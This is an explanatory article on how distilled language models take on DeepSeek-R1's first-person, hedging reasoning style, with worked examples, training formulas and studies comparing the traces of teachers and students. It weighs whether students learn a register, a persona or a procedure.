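# How Distilled Language Models Take On the Reasoning Style of Their Teachers

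## Reasoning traces, distillation, and the difference between a register and a persona

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. In distillation, developers collect the written reasoning of a large model, the teacher, and train a smaller model, the student, to predict it word by word. Students then score better on mathematics and programming tests, and they also write like the teacher, down to its filler words and expressions of doubt. One widely used teacher is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025 with its reasoning visible. Researchers disagree about whether the student has picked up a register, which is a way of writing that any model can learn, much as a new lawyer learns legal English, or a persona, which is a particular character whose habits and values come along with the words. The distinction matters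 for predicting what a student will do outside mathematics.

One problem in GSM8K, a test set of grade-school word problems, is to find how many bolts of fibre a robe takes in all if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half as much white. The dataset's own solution, which *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* (2025) reprints, is two lines long. DeepSeek-R1 writes about 400 words before it answers, and Marjanović, Patel and colleagues print them in full in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025).

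| | Dataset's solution | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | none | "Okay, so I've got this math problem here" |
| Remark about the writer | none | "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems" |
| Working | 2/2 = 1, then 2 + 1 = 3 | the same sums in sentences, ending "That gives me 3 bolts in total" |
| Doubt | none | "Wait, let me make sure I'm not making a mistake here" |
| Second look | none | "Is there another way to interpret this?" |
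| Close | 3 | "I think I'm confident now" |

The mathematics is the same in both columns. R1's text adds the first person, a conversational opening and hedges such as "maybe" and "I think", and it repeatedly reopens steps that looked settled. It reaches 3 about halfway through, then returns three times to the assumption that "half that much" means half of the blue, confirming it each time. Marjanović and colleagues call such repetition rumination. Abandoning or revising an earlier step is generally called backtracking, though nothing here needed revising. The model then gives the user the solution in three numbered steps that contain no "Hmm".

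*LYNX* (2025), a paper on stopping such reasoning early, prints a much smaller model's response to the same robe problem. The response begins "Okay, so I have this problem here". Its next remark, "Hmm, let me try to figure this out step by step", matches R1's word for word. After reaching 3, it continues, as R1's does, with "Wait" and a mention of a possible mistake.

A reasoning trace, or trace, is the text a model writes before its answer. The answer is the text that follows, addressed to the user. Trace voice is the recognisable style of a trace: its pronouns, openings, hedges, rhythm and self-talk (remarks the model addresses to itself).

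### How a model comes to write traces

A reasoning model's trace and answer both consist of tokens (words or pieces of words), and no separate component produces the trace. Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, explains that the model emits special marker tokens around the trace, and that ordinary software detects these markers and routes the trace into a separate stream. He calls the placement of the trace a "learned convention".

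Underneath lies a base model, a network that has learned only to predict the next token across a very large body of text. It will continue a recipe as a recipe and a quarrel as a quarrel. Developers can turn it into a reasoning model by reinforcement learning on checkable problems: the model attempts questions whose results a program can verify, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the recipe. For each question the model writes a group of attempts. Each attempt *i* earns a reward $r_i$, and its weight in training is

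$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

so that an attempt counts for more when most of its group failed. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. DeepSeek rewarded a correct result and the placing of the working between the markers. Tone earned nothing. But the weight applies to the whole attempt, and a "Wait" that happens to sit in a successful one gets the same push as the algebra next to it.

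DeepSeek applied this directly to a base model, with no example traces, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. For R1, the company added example traces, some of which human annotators had edited, so both editing and reward shaped its voice.

### Why the training loss copies wording

Distillation is older than reasoning models. In the classical form, which goes back to Hinton and colleagues in 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible output. Kim and Rush proposed in 2016 that the teacher should instead write out complete sequences for the student to learn from. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) distinguishes both from reasoning distillation, which passes on the intermediate working too. In practice reasoning distillation mostly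 uses the method of Kim and Rush, and *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) shows that their objective reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text. For a question *x* and a teacher's text of *T* tokens, $y_1$ to $y_T$, the student minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the teacher's next token given the question and the teacher's previous tokens. Some versions, such as the one in *LARK* (2026), divide the sum by the length of the trace so that long traces don't outweigh short ones.

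Each token contributes one term to the formula, and the term has the same form whether the token is a digit or a "Hmm". None of the terms measures whether a step is valid.

An invented case gives the size of the effect. Suppose that just after a result appears, the teacher writes "Wait" 20% of the time, while the student, before training, gives "Wait" a probability of 0.1%. Suppose also that the two divide up the remaining probability in the same proportions. Averaged over many traces, the student's loss at that point exceeds the lowest value it could reach by

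$$0.2\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.001} + 0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.999} \approx 1.06 - 0.18 = 0.88 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The excess loss disappears only when the student gives "Wait" a probability of 20%, as the teacher does. Training therefore teaches the student how often and where to use the word. A student that gives a probability of 41% to a digit the teacher is certain of incurs the same loss of 0.88 nats, so uncertain arithmetic and underuse of "Wait" can add the same amount to the loss. On easy problems, underuse of "Wait" probably adds more, because a model that can already add has little to learn from "2 + 1 = 3".

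*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) criticises this loss because it "enforces indiscriminate token-level imitation". The paper is discussing solutions by human experts, which skip steps and contain none of the searching and self-correction found in traces. A student trained on these solutions learns to skip steps too. The loss transmits the style of a textbook as faithfully as that of a trace.

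Changing the loss does not obviously remove the teacher's voice. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, contrast the standard loss, which favours the one token the teacher happened to write, with reverse KL divergence, which compares the student's whole distribution with the teacher's. The 20% for "Wait" is part of that distribution and would transfer either way. The robe problem gives a small example from before long traces became common in this kind of work. *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* compares students trained on one teacher with different losses, and three of them give wrong totals of 5, 6 and 6 bolts. All three still write their sums in the dataset's unusual calculator notation and mark the total with hash signs, as the teacher does.

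### The 2023 imitation study and what came after it

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) had already described that pattern in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, drawn largely from conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without imitation training did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81%, close to the 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT itself. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The imitators did become less toxic, because they had learned ChatGPT's way of declining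 requests. The paper concluded that imitation transfers style far more readily than ability, and that open developers would do better to build stronger base models.

Reasoning distillation transferred ability as well as style. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 72.6% on AIME 2024 for a 32-billion-parameter student built on Qwen2.5, a model family from Alibaba, and reports that distilling R1 into that base model worked better than applying reinforcement learning to it. R1's students were trained on the teacher's working, whereas the students of 2023 had been trained mostly on finished answers. Two other differences complicate the comparison. Base models had improved, as Gudibande and colleagues had urged, and R1's traces deal largely with the sort of problem that the tests contain, whereas the ChatGPT conversations covered a wide range of topics. Imitation aimed at a narrow task had worked even in 2023,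 when Gudibande and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on some 6,000 examples written to resemble Natural Questions and its score rose from 20 to 27.

Since 2025, distilled models have acquired their teachers' voice and ability together, so test scores alone cannot show whether the voice contributed to the gain.

### Register, persona, procedure

In linguistics, a register is a variety of language that goes with a situation. M. A. K. Halliday and his co-authors popularized the term in the 1960s to separate variation by user, such as dialect, from variation by use. One speaker knows many registers and switches between them in the course of a day. Halliday and Ruqaiya Hasan later described the situation by its field (what is going on), tenor (the relation between the participants) and mode (the channel, including whether the text is prepared or improvised). The corpus linguist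 Douglas Biber measured registers by looking for features that turn up together in texts from the same situation. First-person pronouns, contractions and hedges, for example, cluster in conversation.

Reasoning traces fit this scheme. The field is problem-solving, and the only addressee is the writer. The mode is text that cannot be revised, because a language model produces its tokens in order and cannot delete one. Any correction therefore has to appear in the text, and "Wait" is one way to introduce it. If traces are a register, a student that learns from R1 has learned only how one writes in that situation.

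Some researchers already treat the voice as a convention that a prompt can request. To get traces from an OpenAI model, *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) prompted it to summarise the steps behind a known answer and to start with "Okay, ", which produced usable text for 2,408 of 2,674 examples. This shows only that a model can adopt an opening on request, and the opening is the easiest part to adopt. Marjanović and colleagues provide better evidence that the manner is one option among several. They found that Qwen3 reasons much as R1 does, while gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, follows a very different pattern.

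A persona is a stable character, with a self-description, values, and dispositions that predict behaviour from one situation to the next. The most familiar example is the assistant persona, the character that a developer trains a model to present in its answers, with a name, a maker, and requests it will refuse. Researchers use the term loosely. Gudibande and colleagues, for example, treat "style" and "persona" as interchangeable, but they need to be distinguished here. On the persona reading, "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems" expresses a character's diffidence. A student that learns to write such sentences would therefore acquire a diffident, careful character, and should show the same diffidence when a user asks about a rash or about the model itself. In Halliday's terms, this reading attributes the variation to the speaker (his "user"). Theorists also dispute whether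 the character would be the teacher's or one already latent in the student.

A procedure reading treats the phrases as functional steps in the reasoning, without reference to character. Everything a model writes becomes part of the input for its next token, so writing "Wait" makes a check more likely to follow, and a check sometimes finds an error. Marjanović and colleagues divide R1's traces into a definition of the problem, a first pass that yields a provisional result, any number of reconsiderations, and a final decision. "Wait" and "Alternatively" typically begin a reconsideration. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) provides the most direct support so far for the procedure reading. Students trained only on flawed traces did nearly as well as students trained in the usual way, and students improved substantially even when they could already solve every training problem. Neither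 group can have learned many new facts, and according to the paper, they learned a pattern of reasoning. The result does not isolate the effect of the phrases, though, since flawed traces presumably contain the checks as well as the phrases that introduce them.

R1's behaviour on the robe problem is evidence against a generous version of the procedure reading. R1 confirmed one obvious assumption three times, which accomplished nothing, and Marjanović and colleagues doubt that such re-examination reflects real monitoring of progress. Figures from *LYNX* suggest that the value of the extra text depends on the problem. When a model writes "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively", the method estimates from the model's internal state whether the answer is already right, and if so ends the trace there. With one cautious setting, a 1.5-billion-parameter student of R1 improved from 68.0% to 76.2% on MATH-500,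 a standard mathematics test, while writing 35.5% fewer tokens. On AIME 2024, the most aggressive setting lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 70% to 47%. That test has only thirty problems, and ending a trace removes calculations along with self-talk, but the model evidently needed some of the text after "wait" to solve the hard problems.

The three readings can overlap. Legal English is a register, and some of its formulas also have legal effect.

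### What each reading predicts

| | Register | Persona | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| How little data is needed | Little, because the base model has already read people thinking aloud | Little if the base model already contains such a character, otherwise a lot | Little if the base model can already check its work; scores rise with the voice |
| Transfer across model families | Easy and fairly even | Uneven, because each student starts with its own character | The voice transfers widely, the benefit only to students able to do the checks |
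| Confinement to the trace | Strong | Weak: the character shows in answers and conversation | Follows hard problems to wherever there is room for working |
| Survival when traces are in plain prose | Scores survive, the voice does not | Values survive the loss of the voice | Scores survive if the checks do |
| Identity and values | Stay behind | Come along | Stay behind |

*Towards Reasoning Era* (2025), a survey, cites three projects, LIMO, s1 and RedStar, whose results suggest that students do not need large numbers of traces. This is weak evidence for any of the three readings, because a student that learns from few traces might be adopting a familiar register, taking on a persona it had seen in earlier training, or using a skill it already had. The order in which style and scores change would be better evidence. If the style is complete after a few hundred traces and the scores keep rising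 for thousands more, the two are at least partly separate, which fits the register reading better than the procedure reading.

Under both the register and procedure readings, the voice should transfer from one model family to another, but the readings differ on which students should benefit. Li and colleagues gave students the first quarter, half or three quarters of a correct solution and let them finish it. Within the Qwen3 family, a student with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded 71.0% of the time and one with 4 billion succeeded 91.9% of the time. A small student may therefore write "Wait" in all the right places but be unable to carry out the step that should follow. Such a student would be good evidence that a model can learn the voice without the procedure, but its failure would be weak evidence about the effect of model family.

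The register and procedure readings are also hard to tell apart on confinement, because hard problems and traces nearly always occur together. Cases where a developer has switched the trace off are more informative. Ronacher mentions older models that, with thinking disabled, wrote their reasoning into a command-line tool and had the output thrown away. It looks as if the models needed somewhere to work through the problem, which fits the procedure reading. But this is an anecdote, and a defender of the register reading can reply that the situation still called for thinking aloud. Of the three readings, only the persona reading would readily explain self-talk in a condolence letter.

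Experimenters have to be most careful when rewording traces. Suppose someone rewrites R1's traces as plain prose, keeps every check, and finds that students learn just as well. Both the register reading and a moderate procedure reading predict this result, so it refutes only the strict claim that the traces work because of their specific words. To distinguish between those two readings, the experimenter must also keep "Wait" and "Hmm" while removing the checks they introduce.

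The persona reading differs most clearly from both rivals on identity and values, since it alone predicts that a student will pick these up along with the teacher's voice. But distillation data usually includes the teacher's answers as well as its traces, and the answers contain refusals, opinions and sometimes the teacher's name. In 2023, models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its caution without seeing any traces. A student that takes on R1's values may therefore not have got them from R1's voice. To support the persona reading, a student would have to learn from traces alone, on subjects where the teacher's values never came up, and still take on those values.

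## Developers' records of how DeepSeek-R1's voice was made

DeepSeek has published three accounts of how it trained R1, and only the later two explain the voice. In the January 2025 preprint of *DeepSeek-R1*, the company said it added example traces mainly for readability, because R1-Zero mixed languages and did not format its answers for a reader. The preprint does not mention pronouns or a conversational tone. The supplement to the version that *Nature* published that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, covers both, as does a revised preprint of January 2026. According to the supplement, DeepSeek deliberately gave R1 its first-person, conversational manner by having people and then a language model rewrite R1-Zero's traces.

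### R1-Zero's traces before the rewriting

R1-Zero received almost no instruction on how to write. Its prompt described a conversation between a user and an assistant in which the assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers. DeepSeek did not ask the model to reflect or to try particular strategies, because it wanted to see what reinforcement learning would produce on its own. The prompt did give R1-Zero a minimal role, that of an assistant.

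DeepSeek prints one excerpt from an intermediate version of R1-Zero, in which the model works on $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$. The excerpt begins in textbook style ("let's start by squaring both"), then switches to "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It continues with "We started with the equation" and, soon after, "I could square both sides again". R1-Zero therefore produced self-talk, and an occasional "I", before any annotator edited its traces. DeepSeek says that R1-Zero generally used "we" or no first-person pronoun and that R1 used "I" more often, but it gives no counts for either model. "We" is also the usual pronoun in mathematical writing, so its use in R1-Zero may simply reflect the textbook register.

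DeepSeek counted ten words of doubt and checking chosen by three experts, including "wait", "mistake", "however", "verify" and "check", and their total rose five- to sevenfold during R1-Zero's training. Traces grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens over the same period, so much of that rise may come from there being more text to count. Length is a poorer explanation for "wait", which was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and scores and trace lengths both jumped. The records do not show whether the extra room encouraged "wait", but the word became common while DeepSeek was rewarding only correct results and the right format, as the procedure reading would predict.

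R1-Zero's style could also have come from other models. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was trained on web pages and e-books, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 did not learn from copied OpenAI reasoning, though the base model would have taken in whatever AI text was online. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure, but thought other laboratories' replications showed that the recipe works without such copying. The dates also support DeepSeek's account. The base model's training data end in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, so the data probably included many ChatGPT answers but few long machine-written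 reasoning traces.

Outsiders cannot check any of this, because DeepSeek has not published the training data. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an AI governance researcher responds to the Nature paper by proposing mandatory data documentation and independent audits.

### The cold start

DeepSeek calls R1's first round of fine-tuning the cold start, since it gives the model something to imitate before reinforcement learning begins. The company made the examples in five steps:

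1. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of several thousand problems.
2. DeepSeek kept the solutions that reached the correct result in a readable format. An algebra program compared the mathematical results, and simple rules caught repetition and mixed languages.
3. Human annotators recast traces in "a more natural, human conversational style".
4. A language model rewrote further traces, with the annotators' work in its prompt as examples to follow.
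5. People checked everything the language model had produced for quality and consistency.

DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, polished the traces and translated any that were not in the language of the question. DeepSeek wanted each trace to be in the first person, begin by making sense of the problem, and then reason in detail, with reflection and verification. R1's opening on the robe problem, "Okay, so I've got this math problem here", fits these preferences closely. The preferences cover both procedure and style, so the cold start mixed the two. A student that learns from R1 learns from traces that DeepSeek had selected for both.

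DeepSeek made the answers formal, unlike the traces. R1-Zero had given only a bare result after its trace, so DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 write a proper solution from each trace. The prompt included "Be clean and concise. Avoid colloquial language." It also banned phrases such as "thought process". This prompt is a likely reason that R1's answer to the robe problem contains no "Hmm". DeepSeek thus trained one model to be chatty before the marker and formal after it. This makes R1 a poor subject for testing whether self-talk stays inside the trace. Under the persona reading, self-talk should spread to answers, but DeepSeek trained R1 on answers that had none.

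For very simple sums, DeepSeek prompted DeepSeek-V3 with short examples. The example trace for 1 plus 2 begins "I need to determine the sum of 1 and 2" and ends after the addition. It uses the first person without hedging or rechecking, so in the company's own examples, a trace can use "I" without expressing doubt. R1's trace on the robe problem was still long, despite these short examples.

### The motive, and the two warnings

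DeepSeek describes its motive as "primarily product-driven". It reports that users find a response more intuitive and engaging when the reasoning reads like a person thinking in the first person. In the same paragraph of the supplement, DeepSeek warns that such patterns may lead users to trust the model more than they should. It also warns that the "vivid reasoning patterns" mostly reflect "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and do not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence. Neither warning is in the first preprint. Scientific American reports that DeepSeek toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions in response to the referees, which may be why it added the warnings.

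The second warning is hard to reconcile with the paper's main claim. DeepSeek argues that self-reflection and verification emerged from reinforcement learning without anyone teaching them, but then attributes R1's vivid patterns to its own engineering. The two statements are compatible if "vivid" refers to presentation, in which case R1-Zero learned to recheck its work and the annotators made this sound like a person talking. This is the more natural reading because the paragraph is about pronouns and conversational style, but DeepSeek does not say so explicitly.

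The persona reading is compatible with R1's voice having been engineered. Developers engineer the assistant persona too, largely by example, and a character that began as an editorial decision can still shape behaviour. But the record weakens the case that R1's tone reflects a temperament it developed by itself. When R1 writes "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems", it is using a style that DeepSeek chose because users liked it.

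### What happened to the voice in later training

DeepSeek tested R1 at each stage, labeling the intermediate versions Dev1 to Dev3. The table gives scores on AIME 2024, CNMO 2024 (a Chinese high-school olympiad) and IF-Eval, which measures whether a model follows instructions about format.

| Version | Training | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Base model, reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 |
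| Dev1 | Base model, fine-tuned on the cold-start traces | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 plus reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| Dev3 | Base model again, fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Dev3 plus reinforcement learning that includes user preferences | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 |

The revised *DeepSeek-R1* gives R1-Zero 77.9% on AIME, where the first preprint gave 71.0%.

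R1-Zero scored 77.9% and Dev1 scored 59.0%, but R1-Zero had been through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning and Dev1 had been through none, so the gap does not show that a friendlier voice reduced ability. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to the small size of the cold-start set. It is fairer to compare Dev1 with the base model, which scored 15.6% before R1-Zero's training. Training on a few thousand edited traces raised that score to 59.0% and also gave the model its friendlier voice.

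However, R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on CNMO and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% versus 75.8%). DeepSeek's opinion of the rewriting seems to have shifted. It credited the human-designed pattern with better performance in the first preprint, but concedes in the supplement that R1-Zero's raw traces may have potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors". DeepSeek doesn't report training the same base model on the same traces with and without the rewriting, which it would need to do to settle how the rewriting affected performance.

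During the reinforcement learning that produced Dev2, DeepSeek also rewarded one feature of style directly, the share of a trace's words that are in the right language:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}$$

DeepSeek added the share of words in the target language to the reward for a correct result. Even small differences in this share can strongly affect training. Suppose the target language is English and all 16 attempts at a question are correct, but 8 are entirely in English and 8 have 5% of their words in Chinese. Their rewards differ by only 0.05, but the weighting formula divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.025, so the English-only attempts get a weight of +1 and the others −1. On questions the model always gets right, language would therefore affect training as strongly as correctness does on other questions.

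DeepSeek tested whether the reward for keeping to one language was necessary by continuing to train one of R1's small students with and without it. Without the reward, the student's reasoning traces gradually began to mix languages. The reward prevented this but slightly lowered coding scores. Training on good examples was evidently not enough to keep the traces in one language once only correctness was rewarded. R1 kept using "I" and "Hmm" even though neither had a reward of its own.

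Training used user preferences only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. The reward model for helpfulness scored only the answer, while the one for safety scored both the answer and the trace. Traces therefore earned no direct reward for friendliness, although a trace that led to a popular answer would share in that answer's reward. The conversational manner came mainly from the examples.

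### The 800,000 samples

Dev2, which got its voice from a few thousand rewritten traces, generated most of the data for the second round of fine-tuning. DeepSeek had it attempt each problem several times, kept only correct responses, and threw out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The company then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the roughly 600,000 traces that remained, so R1 is in this sense a distilled model itself.

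| Domain | Samples | Average tokens | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49% | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26% | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22% | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | | |

Mathematics and code make up 92% of the tokens, a share calculated from DeepSeek's counts and averages. A model trained on this set therefore learns the voice almost entirely from problems with checkable answers. In one of the mathematics samples, the writer derives a formula, then writes, "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps". The writer rechecks the steps, finds nothing wrong, and reaches the correct result.

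DeepSeek took the general samples, which cover writing, factual questions and translation, from the data it had used to train DeepSeek-V3. For some of these tasks, it prompted DeepSeek-V3 to write a trace before the answer, but a greeting such as "hello" got no trace. Under DeepSeek's rules, the thinking should be conversational, with short paragraphs and no technical formatting such as markdown. Most importantly, the thinking should begin by working out who the user is, what situation they are in and what they need, including needs they have not mentioned. People checked the results. DeepSeek reports that these "artificial reasoning traces" helped the model interpret requests, but it gives no figures.

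In DeepSeek's instructions for traces, the rules on paragraphs and tone describe a style of writing. The rule about unstated needs comes closest to describing character, because a habit of asking what someone really wants is a disposition that could also appear well outside a trace.

One general sample is a response to a request for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". The trace begins "Okay, I need to help the user" and soon adds "Hmm, ending with that specific line suggests a twist". It includes a plan for a rhyme scheme and two stanzas, but no checking or revision. The "Hmm" introduces an idea about the poem, so the word can appear without the check that accompanies it on the procedure reading. If DeepSeek made this sample the way it describes, the writer was probably DeepSeek-V3, a chat model following instructions about style. That would favour the register reading, because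 a model with no training on R1's traces would have produced a reasonable imitation of the voice when asked.

The general portion also includes what DeepSeek calls "self-cognition" data, which is text about what the model is. DeepSeek does not say how many of these samples there are. Because of them, a student that claims to be DeepSeek's model may only be repeating an answer it was trained on.

### The six official students

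DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on the same set for two to three epochs (passes through the data) and applied no reinforcement learning afterwards. The scores are from the first preprint.

| Student | Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 |
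| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 |

With more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no example traces, Qwen2.5-32B reached only 47.0% on AIME.

On AIME, each student built on Llama, a model family from Meta, scored below a smaller Qwen student, though the larger Llama had the highest MATH-500 score of the six students. The starting models differ too much for these scores to count as evidence about character. The two smallest Qwen models had extra training in mathematics, and the larger Llama was already a finished assistant with its own persona. It would be interesting to look for a clash between that persona and the new voice, but *DeepSeek-R1* does not measure how the students write.

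The data used to train these models was produced before the final stage of R1's training, so the usual description of them as students of R1 is also slightly inaccurate. Their reasoning samples came from Dev2, and their general samples drew on DeepSeek-V3's data. In the final stage, R1's score on ArenaHard, a test in which a language model judges the quality of answers, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. The students cannot have learned any helpfulness or caution that R1 acquired in that stage from this data. If one of them resembles the finished R1 in its values, the resemblance must come from earlier training that the two share or from another source.

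### A different teacher: gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open reasoning models, in August 2025. Marjanović and colleagues found their reasoning pattern very different from R1's. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a format with three named channels: "analysis" for the trace, "commentary" for calls to tools, and "final" for text meant for the user. OpenAI tells developers to remove the traces of earlier turns as a conversation continues. The analysis channel is therefore closer to scratch paper than to R1's traces, which DeepSeek styled for readers.

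A keyword in the prompt sets the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and the average trace gets longer with each level. On AIME 2024 without tools, the larger model scores 56.3%, 80.4% and 95.8% at the three levels. So at least the length of its traces can be changed on request without changing the model, as one would expect of a register.

Unlike DeepSeek, OpenAI attributes personality to reinforcement learning. It trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those behind its o3 model, and writes that "because of" this the models have a personality similar to that of the models in ChatGPT. If that is right, training a model to reason can also shape its character. But OpenAI does not define personality or specify whether the word covers the analysis channel, and it offers this explanation in passing, without testing it.

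In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI does not mention annotators rewriting traces or a preferred pronoun. It may have omitted such steps, so the card does not show that the model's style arose without editing. DeepSeek and OpenAI both used reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, but the resulting traces differ widely, so rewarding correct answers does not by itself produce phrasing like "Okay, so I've got this math problem here".

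## Measured comparisons of teachers' and students' traces

R1 and gpt-oss write very different traces, so if students copy their teacher's style, R1's students should write differently from gpt-oss's. Researchers have tested this by counting words, labelling the kinds of steps in a trace, and calculating how likely each sentence was under different models. After training, students mostly write much like their training text, even when they wrote quite differently before. But some of the resemblance could have arisen without copying, and on easy problems R1's students differ from R1 more than a model from another developer does.

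### Counting words

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on R1's responses to the 920 AIME problems set between 1983 and 2023. They kept every response, including the roughly 15% that were wrong, and made five passes through the data. They compared the resulting model with three that other groups had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning, using between 8,000 and 57,000 problems and no example traces. Such models, of which R1-Zero is the best known, are called zero-RL models.

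All the models then attempted AIME 2024, and Hu and colleagues counted three groups of words in their responses:

- "anthropomorphic" words, such as "okay", "hmm", "wait", "maybe" and "hold on"
- connectors, such as "but", "however" and "alternatively"
- mathematical words, such as "define", "denote" and "simplify"

The student often used words from the first two groups, and its word frequencies clearly resembled R1's. DAPO-32B, the highest-scoring zero-RL model on that test, almost never wrote "wait", "maybe" or "alternatively". On one problem it began "To approach this math problem step by step", while the student began "Okay, so I need to find" and soon added "Hmm". The two models used mathematical words about equally often. The student's responses were longer, averaging 13,975 tokens against 7,916, but that difference alone would less than double a word's count, so it can't explain why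 words that were common in the student's responses were almost absent from DAPO-32B's.

The base model wrote much like the zero-RL models, so the student's self-talk must have come from R1's text. An earlier version of the study, *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), describes the zero-RL style as formal and rigidly structured. In R1-Zero, by contrast, "wait" became common under much the same kind of reward. Several explanations for this difference are possible, since DeepSeek's base model is about twenty times larger and the two base models were trained on different text. Hu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning adjusted the frequency of words the base model already used but did not make rare words common.

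They also note that the base model and its zero-RL descendants can verify and backtrack. These models sometimes check their work but hardly ever write "wait", which counts against reading the style strictly as a procedure.

Word counts don't distinguish a "wait" that begins a real check from one that leads nowhere, and they don't show whether the student uses the word in the same places as its teacher. The study also can't show whether the student picks up the voice before the ability, which would help separate the register and procedure readings. Hu and colleagues trained students on as few as 100 examples, which was enough to beat all three zero-RL models on AIME 2025, but they describe word counts only for the student trained on all 920.

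### A student that lost its "wait"

A student of R1 gains self-talk, but in a chemistry study from October 2026, training removed it. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026) started from Qwen3-8B, which already writes long traces full of second thoughts, and trained it to predict the product of a chemical reaction from its ingredients. The teacher, Kimi K3, is a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It wrote an explanation for each of 40,000 reactions taken from patents.

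To measure backtracking, Aneesh and colleagues counted phrases such as "wait", "let me reconsider" and "alternatively". They finalized the list before running their experiments on prompts and feedback.

| Text | Phrases per 1,000 tokens | Traces with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 11.9 | 100% |
| Kimi K3's training traces | 0.23 | 10.6% |
| Student trained on those traces | 0.27 | 12.6% |
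| The same student after two rounds of training on its own outputs | 0.33 | 14.6% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B's responses averaged 3,934 tokens, which works out to about 47 such phrases per response. After training, its reasoning averaged under 500 tokens, with about one such phrase in every eight responses. The student's rate almost exactly matched the rate in its training text, and further training on its own correct answers barely changed the student's rate.

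Kimi K3 may reconsider more often without this prompt, which asked for a concise account of 150 to 300 words under five fixed headings, such as the type of reaction and the role of each reagent. The prompt also gave Kimi K3 the correct product, so it did not have to search for one. Aneesh and colleagues name both as possible causes of the low count but did not separate their effects.

The training text was also Kimi K3's reply to the prompt, without its hidden reasoning. The researchers put this reply between the student's own thinking markers, so the student learned to write as its trace what its teacher had written as an answer. This fits the register reading, in which the examples determine what kind of text belongs between the markers. It is harder to reconcile with a persona reading in which the student's existing character resists the new voice, because three passes through the data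 nearly removed a habit that had appeared in every trace.

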